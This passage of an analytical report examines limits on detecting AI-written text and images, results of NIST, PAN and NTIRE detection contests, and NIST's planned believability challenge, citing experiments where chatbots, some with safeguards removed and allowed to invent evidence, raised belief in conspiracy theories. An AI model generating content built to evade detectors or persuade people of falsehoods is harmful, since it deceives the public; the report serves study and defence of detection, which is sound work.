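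Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts are AI-made, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% when TV is 0.2. Better software can bring a detector closer to this figure but not below it, because the text does not contain the information needed to do better.

A detector can therefore meet a high standard only if human and AI text are very different. By the formula, an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. For suspected plagiarism, Sadasivan and colleagues want a TPR above 90% with an FPR below 1%, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

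The formula also works in reverse, which makes it useful for interpreting contests: a measured AUC sets a minimum for TV. Reversing the scores in the 0.0083 case gives an AUC of 0.9917, and this would be impossible unless TV were at least 0.87. (The figure comes from a limited number of summaries, so it is only an estimate.)

### Whether AI text is approaching the ceiling's low end

To predict that detection will fail, Sadasivan and colleagues have to add an assumption to the theorem, that TV shrinks as language models improve. There are far too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group and compared the resulting sequences. The larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, came closer to human text than the smaller ones.

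This is weak evidence about today's models. Merging thousands of tokens into five groups can hide differences but cannot create any, so the method gives only a lower bound on TV. The true distance could have stayed large while the lower bound fell. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful and polite, which may move their writing away from ordinary human prose even as the models become more capable.

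TV also varies with the writers and the AI being compared. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language do not write from the same distribution, and that an AI's output changes with its version, its prompt and any later editing. The ceiling for NIST's ten assessors against GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling for student essays. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that a developer can also raise TV by adding a watermark.

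Another objection is that language models don't pick tokens truly at random. They use a pseudorandom number generator, which computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed. For a fixed prompt, a model can produce only one text per seed, and a person is very unlikely to write any of these texts word for word. Strictly speaking, TV is therefore close to 1, and the ceiling barely limits detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no practical detector could exploit this without knowing the seed. They prove that the ceiling still holds, to within a negligible amount, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time. The objection is stronger in the second text challenge, because NIST requires identical inputs to give identical outputs. Anyone with a copy of the text generator and the right prompt could rerun it and look for a match. The detector teams receive only the text, so the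 reply still applies to them.

### How more text raises the ceiling

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the formula but dispute the pessimistic conclusion in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They argue that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can collect hundreds of its posts, which makes small differences from human writing easier to detect.

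In the three-text example, a detector that sees two texts chosen independently from the same source gets one of nine possible ordered pairs. The AI produces C twice in a row 16% of the time and the human only 4%, so that pair is stronger evidence of AI than a single C. Over all nine pairs, TV rises from 0.2 to 0.28 and the ceiling on AUC from 0.68 to 0.74. If the two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows.

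How many texts a detector needs depends on how similar the sources are. Chakraborty and colleagues give a number that grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

where TV is the distance for a single text and AUC is the target. Halving TV thus quadruples the number of texts, and raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it. This is the rate for hard cases, where the AI merely favours some texts a little more than people do. If it occasionally writes something that no human would, a single such text settles the question, and far fewer are enough.

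Their experiments with real text support the same conclusion, though one result looks too good. They trained a simple word-counting detector on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. Its AUC was 0.73 when it judged one passage at a time and 0.97 when it judged two from the same source. If the detector's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage should have raised the AUC only to about 0.81. Something else may have raised it further, such as the same passages appearing in both the training and test pairs. The results for length are easier to accept. The AUC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 on short extracts to around 0.9 on longer ones. Rewording the AI texts with a paraphrasing program lowered performance by about 15%, but the detectors still did better on longer texts.

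Sadasivan and colleagues answer that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher cannot ask a student for many essays on the same assignment, and the sentences within one essay depend on each other, so a second paragraph adds less evidence than a second essay would. Chakraborty and colleagues cover dependent sentences in a second theorem, which requires more samples as the dependence gets stronger. Both theorems also assume that everything in the sample comes from the same source, which is false for an account where a person writes some posts and a bot writes others.

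Schnell notes that the two results are compatible. One limits what a detector can learn from a given amount of text, and the other shows how that limit changes with more text. In practice, the limit depends on how much text from one source the detector has. In the pilot, every generator entry contained 10 or 45 summaries of at most 250 words, but detectors had to judge each summary independently. PAN also forbids using one test case to help judge another. Scores from these contests therefore apply better to a teacher with one short essay than to a social network with an account's whole history. The network could detect a generator whose texts pass when judged one at a time.

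## What detection contests have found

In contests held since 2024, the best detectors distinguished AI-made items from human-made ones almost perfectly, while many others did little better than guessing. NIST's text pilot has the most detailed published record. PAN's text contests and the NTIRE 2026 image contest used newer generators and altered items, so they show how far the pilot's results hold elsewhere.

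### Who took part in the text pilot

Lee and Iyer counted 172 registrants from 83 organisations, but only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams submitted anything. Four teams entered on both sides, so there were 13 teams in all. NIST identifies them by codes such as 6655b. Six of the detector teams came from companies, four from universities and one from government. Lee and Iyer wanted more developers of leading models to take part.

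Only three generator teams stayed for the second generator round, and detector teams dropped out too.

| Detector round | Detector teams | Detector submissions | Summaries in test set | Pairings won by detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 50 | 104 | 52% |
| Second | 8 | 137 | 530 | 56% |
| Third | 6 | 161 (one from NIST) | 1,683 | 76% |

A pairing is one detector submission tested against one generator submission. Wins in the last column follow Lee and Iyer's rule, which combines AUC and BrierT.

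Generator teams made 48 submissions, 27 in their first round and 21 in their second. One company, 18126, made 92 of the 161 detector submissions in the third round, and another, 87a8c, made at least 17 of the 21 generator submissions in the second. Because a few teams made most of the submissions, averages over all submissions mostly reflect those teams' work.

### Detecting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the first detector round, all the AI summaries came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detectors' results ranged from perfect to no better than chance, sometimes within one team. Submission 12 from the academic team 6655b had an AUC of 1.000 against GPT-4 and 0.996 against GPT-3.5. Its submission 15 had an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-3.5, because it gave almost every summary, human or AI, a score of zero. Lee and Iyer suspected that some submissions were not "real" attempts, and submission 15 may have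 been one of them.

Of the 50 submissions, Iyer and colleagues list 16, from six teams, as both accurate and reasonably well calibrated against GPT-4. All 16 had an AUC of at least 0.9. Twelve submissions, from four teams, did as well against GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 was more advanced than GPT-3.5 but no harder to detect. All 12 submissions that did well against GPT-3.5 had a higher AUC against GPT-4. Across all 50 submissions, Iyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models (p = 0.11 for AUC). The comparison is rough because GPT-3.5 could summarise only 6 of the 10 topics.

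With so few summaries, chance can affect the scores considerably. If a detector guesses at random on 24 AI summaries and 40 human ones, its AUC will fall between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 19 cases out of 20. Iyer and colleagues single out six pairings in which detectors struggled, with AUCs from 0.34 to 0.48. Guessing would produce roughly the same scores, so they are no evidence that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 seemed more human than the human writers. Good results are also uncertain, since a detector that raises no false alarms on 40 human summaries could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to about 7%.

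Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are now historical. Iyer and colleagues do not say which language models the teams' own generators used, so it is hard to tell how current the later rounds were.

### Detecting the teams' generators

The later rounds added summaries from the generator teams. For the third round, Iyer and colleagues list 41 pairings in which the detector was almost perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.995 and both BrierT and BrierN below 0.0125. One detector, submission 409 from the company b3cd9, accounts for 26 of them, including one against GPT-4. Its AUC was 0.9972 in most of these pairings and never below 0.9969. It was b3cd9's only submission in the round, so the team did not get this result by submitting many versions and keeping the best.

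This is hard to see in the published table because its two columns of submission numbers appear to be swapped. The table lists 24, 31, 32 and others as b3cd9's detectors, all facing generator 409, but the report's appendix lists 409 as b3cd9's detector and 24, 31 and 32 as other teams' generators. The other rows have the same problem, though the team names are in the right columns.

The scores also allow an estimate of the error rate of b3cd9's detector. A detector gets an AUC of 0.9972 if one of the 180 human summaries ties with the AI summaries and the rest score lower. The BrierN of 0.0062 is consistent with this, since one human summary with a score of 1 would add 0.0056. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector therefore probably raised one false alarm on the 180 human summaries, and the BrierN rules out more than four. It missed almost none of the AI summaries in these 26 pairings. This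 is an excellent result, but the human texts came from only ten writers, and the result excludes 24 generator submissions against which the detector did not meet the table's strict limits.

Some of the other near-perfect results are better evidence of an easily detected generator than of a good detector. Five submissions from the company 29d48 had an AUC of 1.0000 against generator submission 186, from the academic team 6fc49, but so did NIST's baseline detector.

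Iyer and colleagues also list 27 pairings from the third round in which the generator won overwhelmingly, with an AUC of 0.5 or less and a BrierT of at least 0.99. In each, the detector rated the AI summaries as almost certainly written by a person. The failures are less varied than the list suggests, because eight of the 27 pairings involve four submissions from team 6655b that had identical results to four decimal places and were probably near-copies of one detector.

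The same generator could fool one detector completely and another not at all. A submission from team 18126 rated GPT-4's summaries as almost certainly human, while b3cd9's detector caught nearly all of them. But some generators were harder to detect in general. Iyer and colleagues found that, on AUC, a few generator submissions beat most detectors and a few detector submissions beat most generators. Consistent with this, b3cd9's detector was almost perfect against only 5 of the 17 generators in the list of overwhelming wins, but against 21 of the other 33.

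### Whether the detectors improved

Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved over the three rounds, because a larger share of AUC scores was close to 1 each time. The win rate in Lee and Iyer's slides also rose, from 52% to 76%. Both comparisons pool all the submissions in each round, and the rounds used different test sets.

The new generators may have been easier to detect. The published lists allow a check, because b3cd9's detector faced generators from both generator rounds at once. It was almost perfect against 14 of the 21 submissions from the second round but only 11 of the 27 from the first, even though each later submission contained 45 summaries instead of 10, which gave the detector more chances to make a mistake. If other detectors also found the newer summaries easier, the win rate would have risen even if no team had changed its software.

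Another possible explanation is that the mix of teams changed. Team 18126's share of submissions grew from 16% in the first round to 57% in the third, which probably mattered more than weaker teams dropping out. Five detector teams left before the third round, but not all of them were weak. Two of them, 0dea0 and 9de37, had first-round submissions with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.987 against GPT-4. A third, 993ad, had one with 0.478.

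A fairer test would follow each team over the same summaries. NIST has the data for this, because the first 104 summaries were in all three test sets, but Iyer and colleagues left that analysis to a later publication. The closest published evidence is the record of team b3cd9, which made one submission per round. Its AUC against GPT-4 rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.9972 in the third, and its BrierN fell from 0.074 to 0.0062. The third test set was larger, and the team had seen its earlier scores, but this detector very probably improved. The 24-point rise in the win rate is much weaker evidence that detectors in general improved. Lee and Iyer described their figures as descriptive statistics, with no estimate of uncertainty.

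### PAN's text contests

PAN is a series of workshops on text forensics, held at CLEF, a European conference on evaluating search and language software. Its detection task is called Voight-Kampff, after the test for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. PAN's participants build detectors, and participants in a partner workshop, ELOQUENT, supply AI texts meant to defeat those detectors.

In the first edition, a detector received two texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and had to decide which was which. PAN received 30 detector submissions and ELOQUENT 4 sets of texts, according to Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024). This format makes detection easier because exactly one of the texts is always AI-made, so the detector can compare the two and needs no threshold. The small example detector used earlier to explain AUC would pick the right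 text in 81% of random pairs, but it would be right only 75% of the time if given one text at a time and a threshold of 0.5.

The 2025 edition moved to single texts, which is what a teacher or editor usually has. It tested how detectors cope with texts altered in ways unknown to the detector teams (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). Teams submitted software, which the organisers ran in a closed environment, whereas NIST's pilot sent the test summaries to the teams.

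The winning detector was Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, fine-tuned partly on deliberately altered text. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that it reached a mean score of 0.989 out of 1. The organisers' baseline, a simple program that compares how often short sequences occur in human and AI texts, scored 0.922 and beat most of the fine-tuned language models on held-out texts. The baseline doesn't take meaning into account, so its high score suggests that the AI texts differed from the human ones in their everyday phrasing. It also makes the winner's score less impressive, though the winner still closed about six-sevenths of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

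PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* lists false positive and false negative rates as separate measures. These are the figures to check before using a detector on real people, because a mean of 0.989 does not show how often the detector would label human writing as AI-generated.

The detectors' success did not extend to texts that a person and an AI had written together. In a second task in 2025, detectors had to classify how much an AI had helped with such a text. In *Unibuc*, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2026) report an F1 of about 99.4% in their own experiments on the plain human-or-AI task. (F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the AI texts and most of the texts it flags are AI-made.) They call their results on mixed texts modest. The near-perfect scores in NIST's pilot, which excluded mixed texts, may not extend to them either. Bevendorff and colleagues report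 that the mixed-text task attracted many submissions but would not return in 2026.

### NTIRE 2026 and altered images

The 2026 edition of NTIRE, a yearly workshop on image processing, included a contest on detecting AI-made images. In *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) describe a data set of 108,750 real images and 185,750 AI-made ones from 42 generators. The contest had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions.

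The organisers took care to remove easy cues. They collected real images from the web, had one AI model describe each of them, and used shortened descriptions as the generators' prompts, so the real and AI-made images showed similar subjects. They also matched the two groups in size, shape and degree of JPEG compression. Otherwise, a detector might have learned only that web photographs tend to be more compressed than fresh AI output.

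The training data came from 20 openly available generators. The organisers kept most of the stronger and newer generators for later stages. None of the generators used in the two final test sets, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, appeared in the official training data.

The organisers altered half of the images in each test set, including both real and AI-made ones. They applied one to five successive changes to each altered image, such as blurring, cropping, adding noise or recompressing the file. They gave the teams software for 12 kinds of change to train with, but used 22 and 24 kinds in the two final test sets.

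Gushchin and colleagues report only AUC, which they chose because it needs no threshold. The equal error rates in the following table are therefore estimates, calculated from each AUC by assuming that the detection scores of real and AI-made images follow bell curves of the same width.

| Team | AUC, unaltered images | AUC, altered images | Estimated equal error rate, unaltered | Estimated equal error rate, altered |
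|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICV (winner) | 0.9974 | 0.9723 | 2% | 9% |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard (third) | 0.9786 | 0.9251 | 8% | 15% |
| Reagvis Labs (seventh) | 0.9452 | 0.8603 | 13% | 22% |
| Shallow Real (ninth) | 0.9953 | 0.8336 | 3% | 25% |

Shallow Real had the third-best AUC on unaltered images but finished last of the nine ranked teams, because the organisers ranked teams on altered images. On unaltered images alone, it would have looked nearly as good as the winner.

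The winning detector had an AUC of 0.9723 on altered images but could still miss many of them. On the same bell-curve assumption, if a user set the threshold to flag only 1% of real images, the detector would catch about 95% of unaltered AI images but only about 65% of altered ones. Ant International came second with an AUC of 0.9721, a difference far too small to show which detector is better.

The top detectors also needed a lot of computing power to build and run. MICV combined six large image models and trained them for about eight hours on 32 data-centre processors. Ant International's detector handled about two images a second on one such processor. That would be fast enough for a newspaper checking a few photographs, but a social network screening every upload would probably want something faster.

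### NIST's image pilot

NIST launched its own image pilot in March 2025. The topics in its plan for generator teams were based on the kind of pictures of people that ordinary internet users upload (NIST, 2025). One sample prompt is for a young man with glasses looking up at the sky. A team could submit up to ten images per topic. One had to come from NIST's prompt exactly as written, and the others from a prompt that the team's system had modified automatically, optionally with up to two sample images. Comparing the two kinds would show how much a better prompt helps an image pass as real. NIST excluded manipulated pictures, such as a real photograph with a different face.

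Detector teams received these images mixed with photographs and with frames from videos and films. NIST (2025) asked each team to score every image and, unlike in the text pilot, to submit the threshold it considered best. These thresholds let NIST report how many real pictures a detector would wrongly flag in actual use, which NTIRE's figures do not show.

NIST removed the metadata that can identify the software used to make an image. It also required the ten images for each topic to have different sizes, chosen from a fixed list. The list includes widescreen film formats, presumably so that a detector could not recognise film frames by their shape. Detectors could still have used compression to identify some images, because video frames usually carry traces of it, while the generator teams had to submit files in a lossless format.

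NIST promised a report on the results with the teams' names removed, but in October 2026 the publications shown on the programme's NIST page covered only the text pilot. So far, the image pilot is therefore useful as a design but not as evidence of how well detectors work.

### Unfamiliar generators

A detector can fail completely on a generator only slightly different from one it handles well. The detector in NIST's text pilot that caught every summary in seven submissions from one generator team missed every summary in two earlier submissions from that team. If it had learned features common to AI writing, its performance should have changed gradually between versions. The abrupt change suggests that it relied on cues that only some versions of the generator produced.

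A team in PAN's 2026 contests found a similar problem in its own software. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a separate task in which detectors had to recognise AI-written chains of reasoning. Some of the team's cues were specific to particular generators. These cues separated human from AI texts very well in training, but none of them appeared in texts on other subjects. General measures, such as the variety of a text's vocabulary and how far a program can compress it, still produced usable values, so the team used only measures of this kind, 44 in all, for the main detection task, which covered essays, news and fiction. These measures can still give wrong results on new material, so the findings explain why the specific cues failed better than they show that the general ones work.

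NTIRE's winner, MICV, had an AUC of 0.9974 on unaltered images from generators that were missing from the official training data. However, the rules let teams add their own data, and MICV trained on images from the Seedream, GPT-Image and Nano Banana families, all of which had members in the final test sets. Its score shows what a well-funded team can achieve by collecting examples from current generators, but is weaker evidence of how its detector would handle a new one.

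Reagvis Labs used only the official training data, so its AUC of 0.945 on unaltered images is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar generators. Shallow Real added one public collection of AI images and reached 0.995. The two teams built their detectors differently, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap. Detectors can evidently recognise many unaltered images from generators absent from their training data, and a wider range of training examples probably helps.

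### Altered items

Several NTIRE teams had more trouble with altered images than with novel ones. All nine ranked teams did worse on altered images. Shallow Real misranked about 1 in 200 pairs of real and AI images when the images were unaltered, and about 1 in 6 when they were altered. The teams had also prepared for this contest. TeleAI-TeleGuard, for example, added three kinds of distortion to its training to match the validation images that the organisers had released for practice. Detectors may therefore do worse on alterations that their developers have not seen.

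Most of these changes can happen without bad intent, because websites and phones routinely resize and compress pictures. People who want AI-made content to pass as human-made can also alter it on purpose.

NIST's text pilot altered texts only by tidying spaces and characters, so its near-perfect AUCs are best compared with NTIRE's figures for unaltered images. PAN's 2025 result, a mean of 0.989 on a test that included altered texts, suggests that developers can train text detectors to withstand some alteration. For a moderator who sees pictures only after several people have copied and reposted them, the NTIRE winner's estimated 9% error rate is a more realistic starting point than its 2%.

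## Measuring whether readers will believe a text

A moderator who knows that an AI wrote a text still knows little about whether anyone will believe it. NIST wants to measure both AI authorship and believability in its second text challenge, the 2026 GenAI Text Challenge.

### The three roles

For each topic NIST supplies, a prompter team writes one prompt for an accurate text and one for a misleading but believable text. Both texts should be fluent and well organised. In its submission, the team marks the accurate kind with a 0 and the misleading kind with a 1.

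Generators then produce a text from each prompt. According to NIST's February 2026 plan, a generator team must register jointly with a prompter and supply prompts of its own.

Detectors receive these texts along with human-written ones and give each a likelihood that it is AI-made and a believability score. In NIST's sample output, one text gets 0.15 and 0.85, meaning that a person probably wrote it and 85% of the public would believe it. Another gets 0.92 and 0.45.

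The identifiers in the sample may also reveal to a detector which text was meant to mislead. The two texts are labelled 00001_0 and 00001_1, and the last digit may repeat the prompter's code. It may only be a counter, but NIST could remove the doubt by using random identifiers.

### The believability score

The believability score is an estimate of the share of general readers who would believe a text's main message, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). NIST plans to check these estimates against the judgements of human readers, who will use a five-step scale:

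| Reader's number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | Firm disbelief |
| 0.2–0.4 | Inclined to disbelieve |
| 0.4–0.6 | Undecided |
| 0.6–0.8 | Inclined to believe |
| 0.8–1.0 | Firm belief |

The detectors' and readers' scales look alike, but a detector estimates what share of people believe the message, while a reader reports how strongly he or she believes it. NIST has not published a rule for turning readers' numbers into a share, and the choice of rule can change which text counts as more believable. Suppose ten people read two texts. All ten give text A 0.65, while six give text B 0.9 and four give it 0.1. Text A has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.58, but if only scores above 0.7 count as belief, six readers believe text B and none believe text A.

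| Way of combining the readers' numbers | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Share of readers at 0.6 or above | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Share of readers at 0.8 or above | 0 | 0.6 |

NIST's web page for the challenge refers to people with "high degrees of belief", which implies a cut-off on the scale, but NIST does not specify a number.

### Truth, persuasion and indistinguishability

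A believability score estimates how convincing a text seems to an unassisted reader, whether or not it is true. In 1932, the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging crops, and most of the birds escaped. A report of this is true, but many people who had never heard of it would suspect a joke, so it might score only 0.3. A false report that a town council has postponed resurfacing a street for two weeks because of a late delivery might score 0.8, because few readers would see a reason to doubt it.

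Both scores would be correct. NIST lets detectors use fact-checking tools to estimate believability, but a detector that relied on them too heavily would score the emu report too high and the street report too low.

Persuasion is a change of belief. Nearly everyone would believe a text saying that smoking causes cancer, but it would persuade hardly anyone, because most people already believe the claim. A text that raised readers' confidence in a strange claim from 5% to 30% would be persuasive, though most of them would still doubt it. To measure persuasion, a researcher has to ask people what they believe before and after they read the text, or compare readers' beliefs with those of people who have not read it. NIST plans only to question readers after they have read the text.

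Believability also differs from indistinguishability, because people can believe a text they know is AI-made and doubt one they know a person wrote. NIST blurs this difference when it treats a high believability score as a sign that a generator's output seems "human-like". Elsewhere in the plan, it describes believability as the ability to produce "incorrect or questionable information" that the user trusts. That definition covers only dubious content, but the score also applies to accurate texts.

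### Two rules for one score

NIST has published two incompatible rules for judging a detector's believability scores. On its web page and in its first plan, of September 2025, NIST wants scores to correlate well with the share of the population that believes the message. In its February 2026 plan, it instead wants lower scores for inaccurate or misleading content, as a sign of "robustness against deception".

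If 80% of readers believe the false street report, no score can both estimate that share accurately and meet the February rule. A score of 0.8 is a perfect estimate but breaks the rule because it is a high score for a falsehood. A score of 0.1 meets the rule but is 70 percentage points too low as an estimate. A compromise of 0.45 is 35 points too low and still fairly high for a falsehood.

A team could lower the false report's score to 0.08 by dividing all its scores by ten. The correlation would not change, because it depends only on the pattern of scores across many texts, but the scores would no longer estimate anything. Dividing the scores would not satisfy the February rule if "lower" means lower than the scores of accurate texts. If 30% of readers believe the accurate emu report, the detector has to score the false report higher than the emu report to match public belief, but lower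 to satisfy the rule.

The conflict also affects prompters and generators. NIST counts believability scores close to 1 as a success for them, and those scores come from the detectors, at least until human readers have checked the scores. Under the February rule, a prompter could get a poor result for a falsehood that would convince most of the public, because the detectors had correctly recognised it as false.

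To apply the February rule, NIST would also have to know which texts are misleading. The code in the submission format records only what the prompter intended, but a generator may write an accurate text from a misleading prompt or make a mistake when given an honest one. In its first plan, NIST gave prompters "a given topic/source document", but the revised plan mentions only a topic statement, so there may be no source to check the text against.

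NIST could resolve the conflict by having the believability score estimate only public belief and asking for a separate estimate of whether the main message is false. A moderator could then start with the texts that score high on both. Lee and Iyer had proposed adding factual accuracy at a later stage of the programme.

### Experiments on belief in AI-written text

In September 2023, DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation, stopped copying other outlets' articles and began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the change to test whether AI made real propaganda more or less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. In a survey experiment, 880 US adults rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with an article's thesis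 and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement well above its level among people who had not read them. The AI-assisted ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the website's credibility hardly changed. Meanwhile, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change. Twenty articles are too few to show that rewriting has no effect on persuasion, and the articles in the two groups came from different sources. But the operators evidently published many more articles without a large loss of persuasiveness.

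The experiment also exposes a gap in NIST's plan. Wack and colleagues had to read an article and agree on its thesis before they could ask about it, and NIST will have to do the same for the "main message" of every text. If an article is accurate apart from one invented sentence, readers could believe its main message without believing that sentence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in conversations. In four experiments with 3,996 US adults, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed it with a chatbot told to argue for or against it, and rated it again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to the researchers' automated fact-check. The researchers allowed the chatbots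 to invent evidence in all but the third experiment.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

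In the first experiment, average belief rose from about 55 to about 68 when the chatbot argued for the theory. On NIST's scale, that is a move from undecided to inclined to believe, but a believability score would record only the final belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so its arguments did not have to pass as human to change their minds.

Truthful claims can mislead too. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, 5.9% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points. They propose that the model selected suggestive facts and left out their context. A fact-checking tool that examined one claim at a time could easily pass such a text.

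When a fifth model, GPT-5.2, was told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused outright in another 15.6%. Average belief fell by 14 points. NIST's plan gives a generator no credit for refusing to mislead, although many people would consider this good behaviour.

Belief was also a poor predictor of what people would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a theory cut the proportion of participants who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations for a theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, even though three of the four models had raised belief substantially. A text that scores high for believability may therefore spread less than expected.

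These effects are probably larger than a single text would have on the general public, because the chatbots could respond to each person's doubts and the researchers included only people who had rated their theory between 25 and 75.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) uses a design closer to NIST's. Participants rated each news fragment on two sliders, one from machine to human and one from fake to legitimate. Researchers can therefore find texts that people recognise as AI-made but still believe. The paper reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and no reliable difference between the ratings of human and machine texts.

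The study's design is more useful than its results. About 98% of the fragments were machine-made, which would leave fewer than 50 judgements of human writing for comparison. The reported totals are also inconsistent. If every participant judged at least five fragments, as Loth and colleagues state, there should be at least 5,270 judgements.

### Whose belief counts

NIST promises to validate the scores with human readers over "a diverse corpus", but it has not said who the readers will be, how many it needs or which topics they will read about. Even "the general public" is vague, because readers in Brazil may believe a claim about the US Congress that readers in Ohio find absurd.

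The choice of readers could change the scores considerably. In the conspiracy experiments, attitudes to AI were the best predictor, among the personal characteristics measured, of how much people changed their minds. People with more trust in AI were more easily persuaded, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political identity, age and religiosity had no reliable effect. A panel with too many frequent AI users might therefore make misleading texts look less persuasive than they are.

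NIST has used such a panel before, for a separate study of attitudes to AI. Its *Information Sheet* offered adults who worked on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $7.25 for about half an hour. MTurk workers are easy to recruit but probably spend more time online than most people. NIST also needs clearance from the White House budget office for such surveys, which may take time.

Readers' answers may also depend on what NIST tells them. According to research cited in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, people tend to trust AI output less than human work. If NIST warned its readers that many of the texts were AI-made, they would probably give lower ratings than people who came across the same texts online.

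How much a text affects belief also varies by topic. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had heard the case for a theory and people who had heard the case against it differed in belief by 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job", but by only 18.3 points for claims of a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base. A detector tested mostly on one kind of topic might do much worse on another.

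The number of judgements needed is easier to estimate. If 50% of a sample of 100 readers believe a text, the true share is probably within about 10 percentage points of 50%. With 20 readers, the margin is about 22 points, which is wider than a step on NIST's scale. The pilot's last test set had 1,683 summaries, so 100 readers for each would mean 168,300 judgements. At 30 texts per person, NIST would need 5,610 people. It would need fewer if it tested only a sample of the texts. It should also avoid showing anyone both texts on the same topic, because the accurate one could reveal that the other is inaccurate.

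Language models would cost less than these readers, but the evidence for using them instead is mixed. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared people's answers about misinformation with answers simulated by models and found only a moderate correlation. Belief and willingness to share were also much more closely linked in the models' answers than in people's. If NIST used models' answers as the answer key, a detector built on a similar model could score well by making the same mistakes.

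### Collecting effective falsehoods

A contest that rewards believable falsehoods will collect a large number of them, along with the prompts that produced them. If NIST adds human ratings, it will also have a ranking of the most believable ones. Someone running an influence operation could copy the best prompts or use the ratings to train a more convincing generator.

NIST replied that developers can train detectors on the data. The reply appears in a footnote to the first plan and on the web page, but not in the February 2026 plan.

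The reply is reasonable up to a point. Developers need examples of misleading text to train a detector, and a contest can supply more varied examples than one laboratory could. But the same examples can also train a generator, and belief ratings are arguably more useful to a propagandist than to a detector developer, who mainly needs to know which texts are false or misleading.

The prompts would add little to what propagandists can already do. DC Weekly was rewriting news with AI in 2023. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory in 88% to 97% of conversations when simply told to make the best possible case for it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an earlier experiment with 697 people in five countries, who were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had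 written them than when people had.

The ratings are the more sensitive part, since propagandists would otherwise have to pay for thousands of judgements to get similar data. NIST may withhold the test set, but it will give participating teams a development set of texts with human believability scores. It could reduce the risk by leaving the ratings of misleading texts out of that set, though detector teams would then have less to learn from. The plan also lets participants publish their research, with no special limit on prompts that produce misleading texts.

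The contest could also mislead the people who rate the texts. Costello and colleagues dealt with this risk by telling participants that the chatbot might have used false information, then having them talk to another chatbot that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. NIST's plan has no such step. Adding a short correction after each misleading text would be sensible, though it might make readers more suspicious of the next one.

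### The schedule

NIST has postponed the challenge repeatedly, and the scored phases no longer have dates:

| Step | First plan, September 2025 | Revised plan, February 2026 | Later dates on the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Discussion with registered teams | 21 January 2026 | 27 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Dry run | 28 January to 25 March 2026 | 25 May to 30 June 2026 | September to October 2026 |
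| Scored evaluation | 22 April to 17 June 2026 | 27 July to 31 August and 28 September to 30 October 2026 | To be decided |

With the dry run still pending in October 2026, NIST can choose between the two rules before any team's ranking depends on them.

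## Challenge problems for AI-written software tests

Testing whether people would believe a text takes many readers. Program code is easier to judge, because a computer can run it and compare the output with the right answer. This takes seconds, and anyone who repeats it should get the same result. But the organiser has to decide the right answer in advance, and mistakes in doing so can make the scores wrong.

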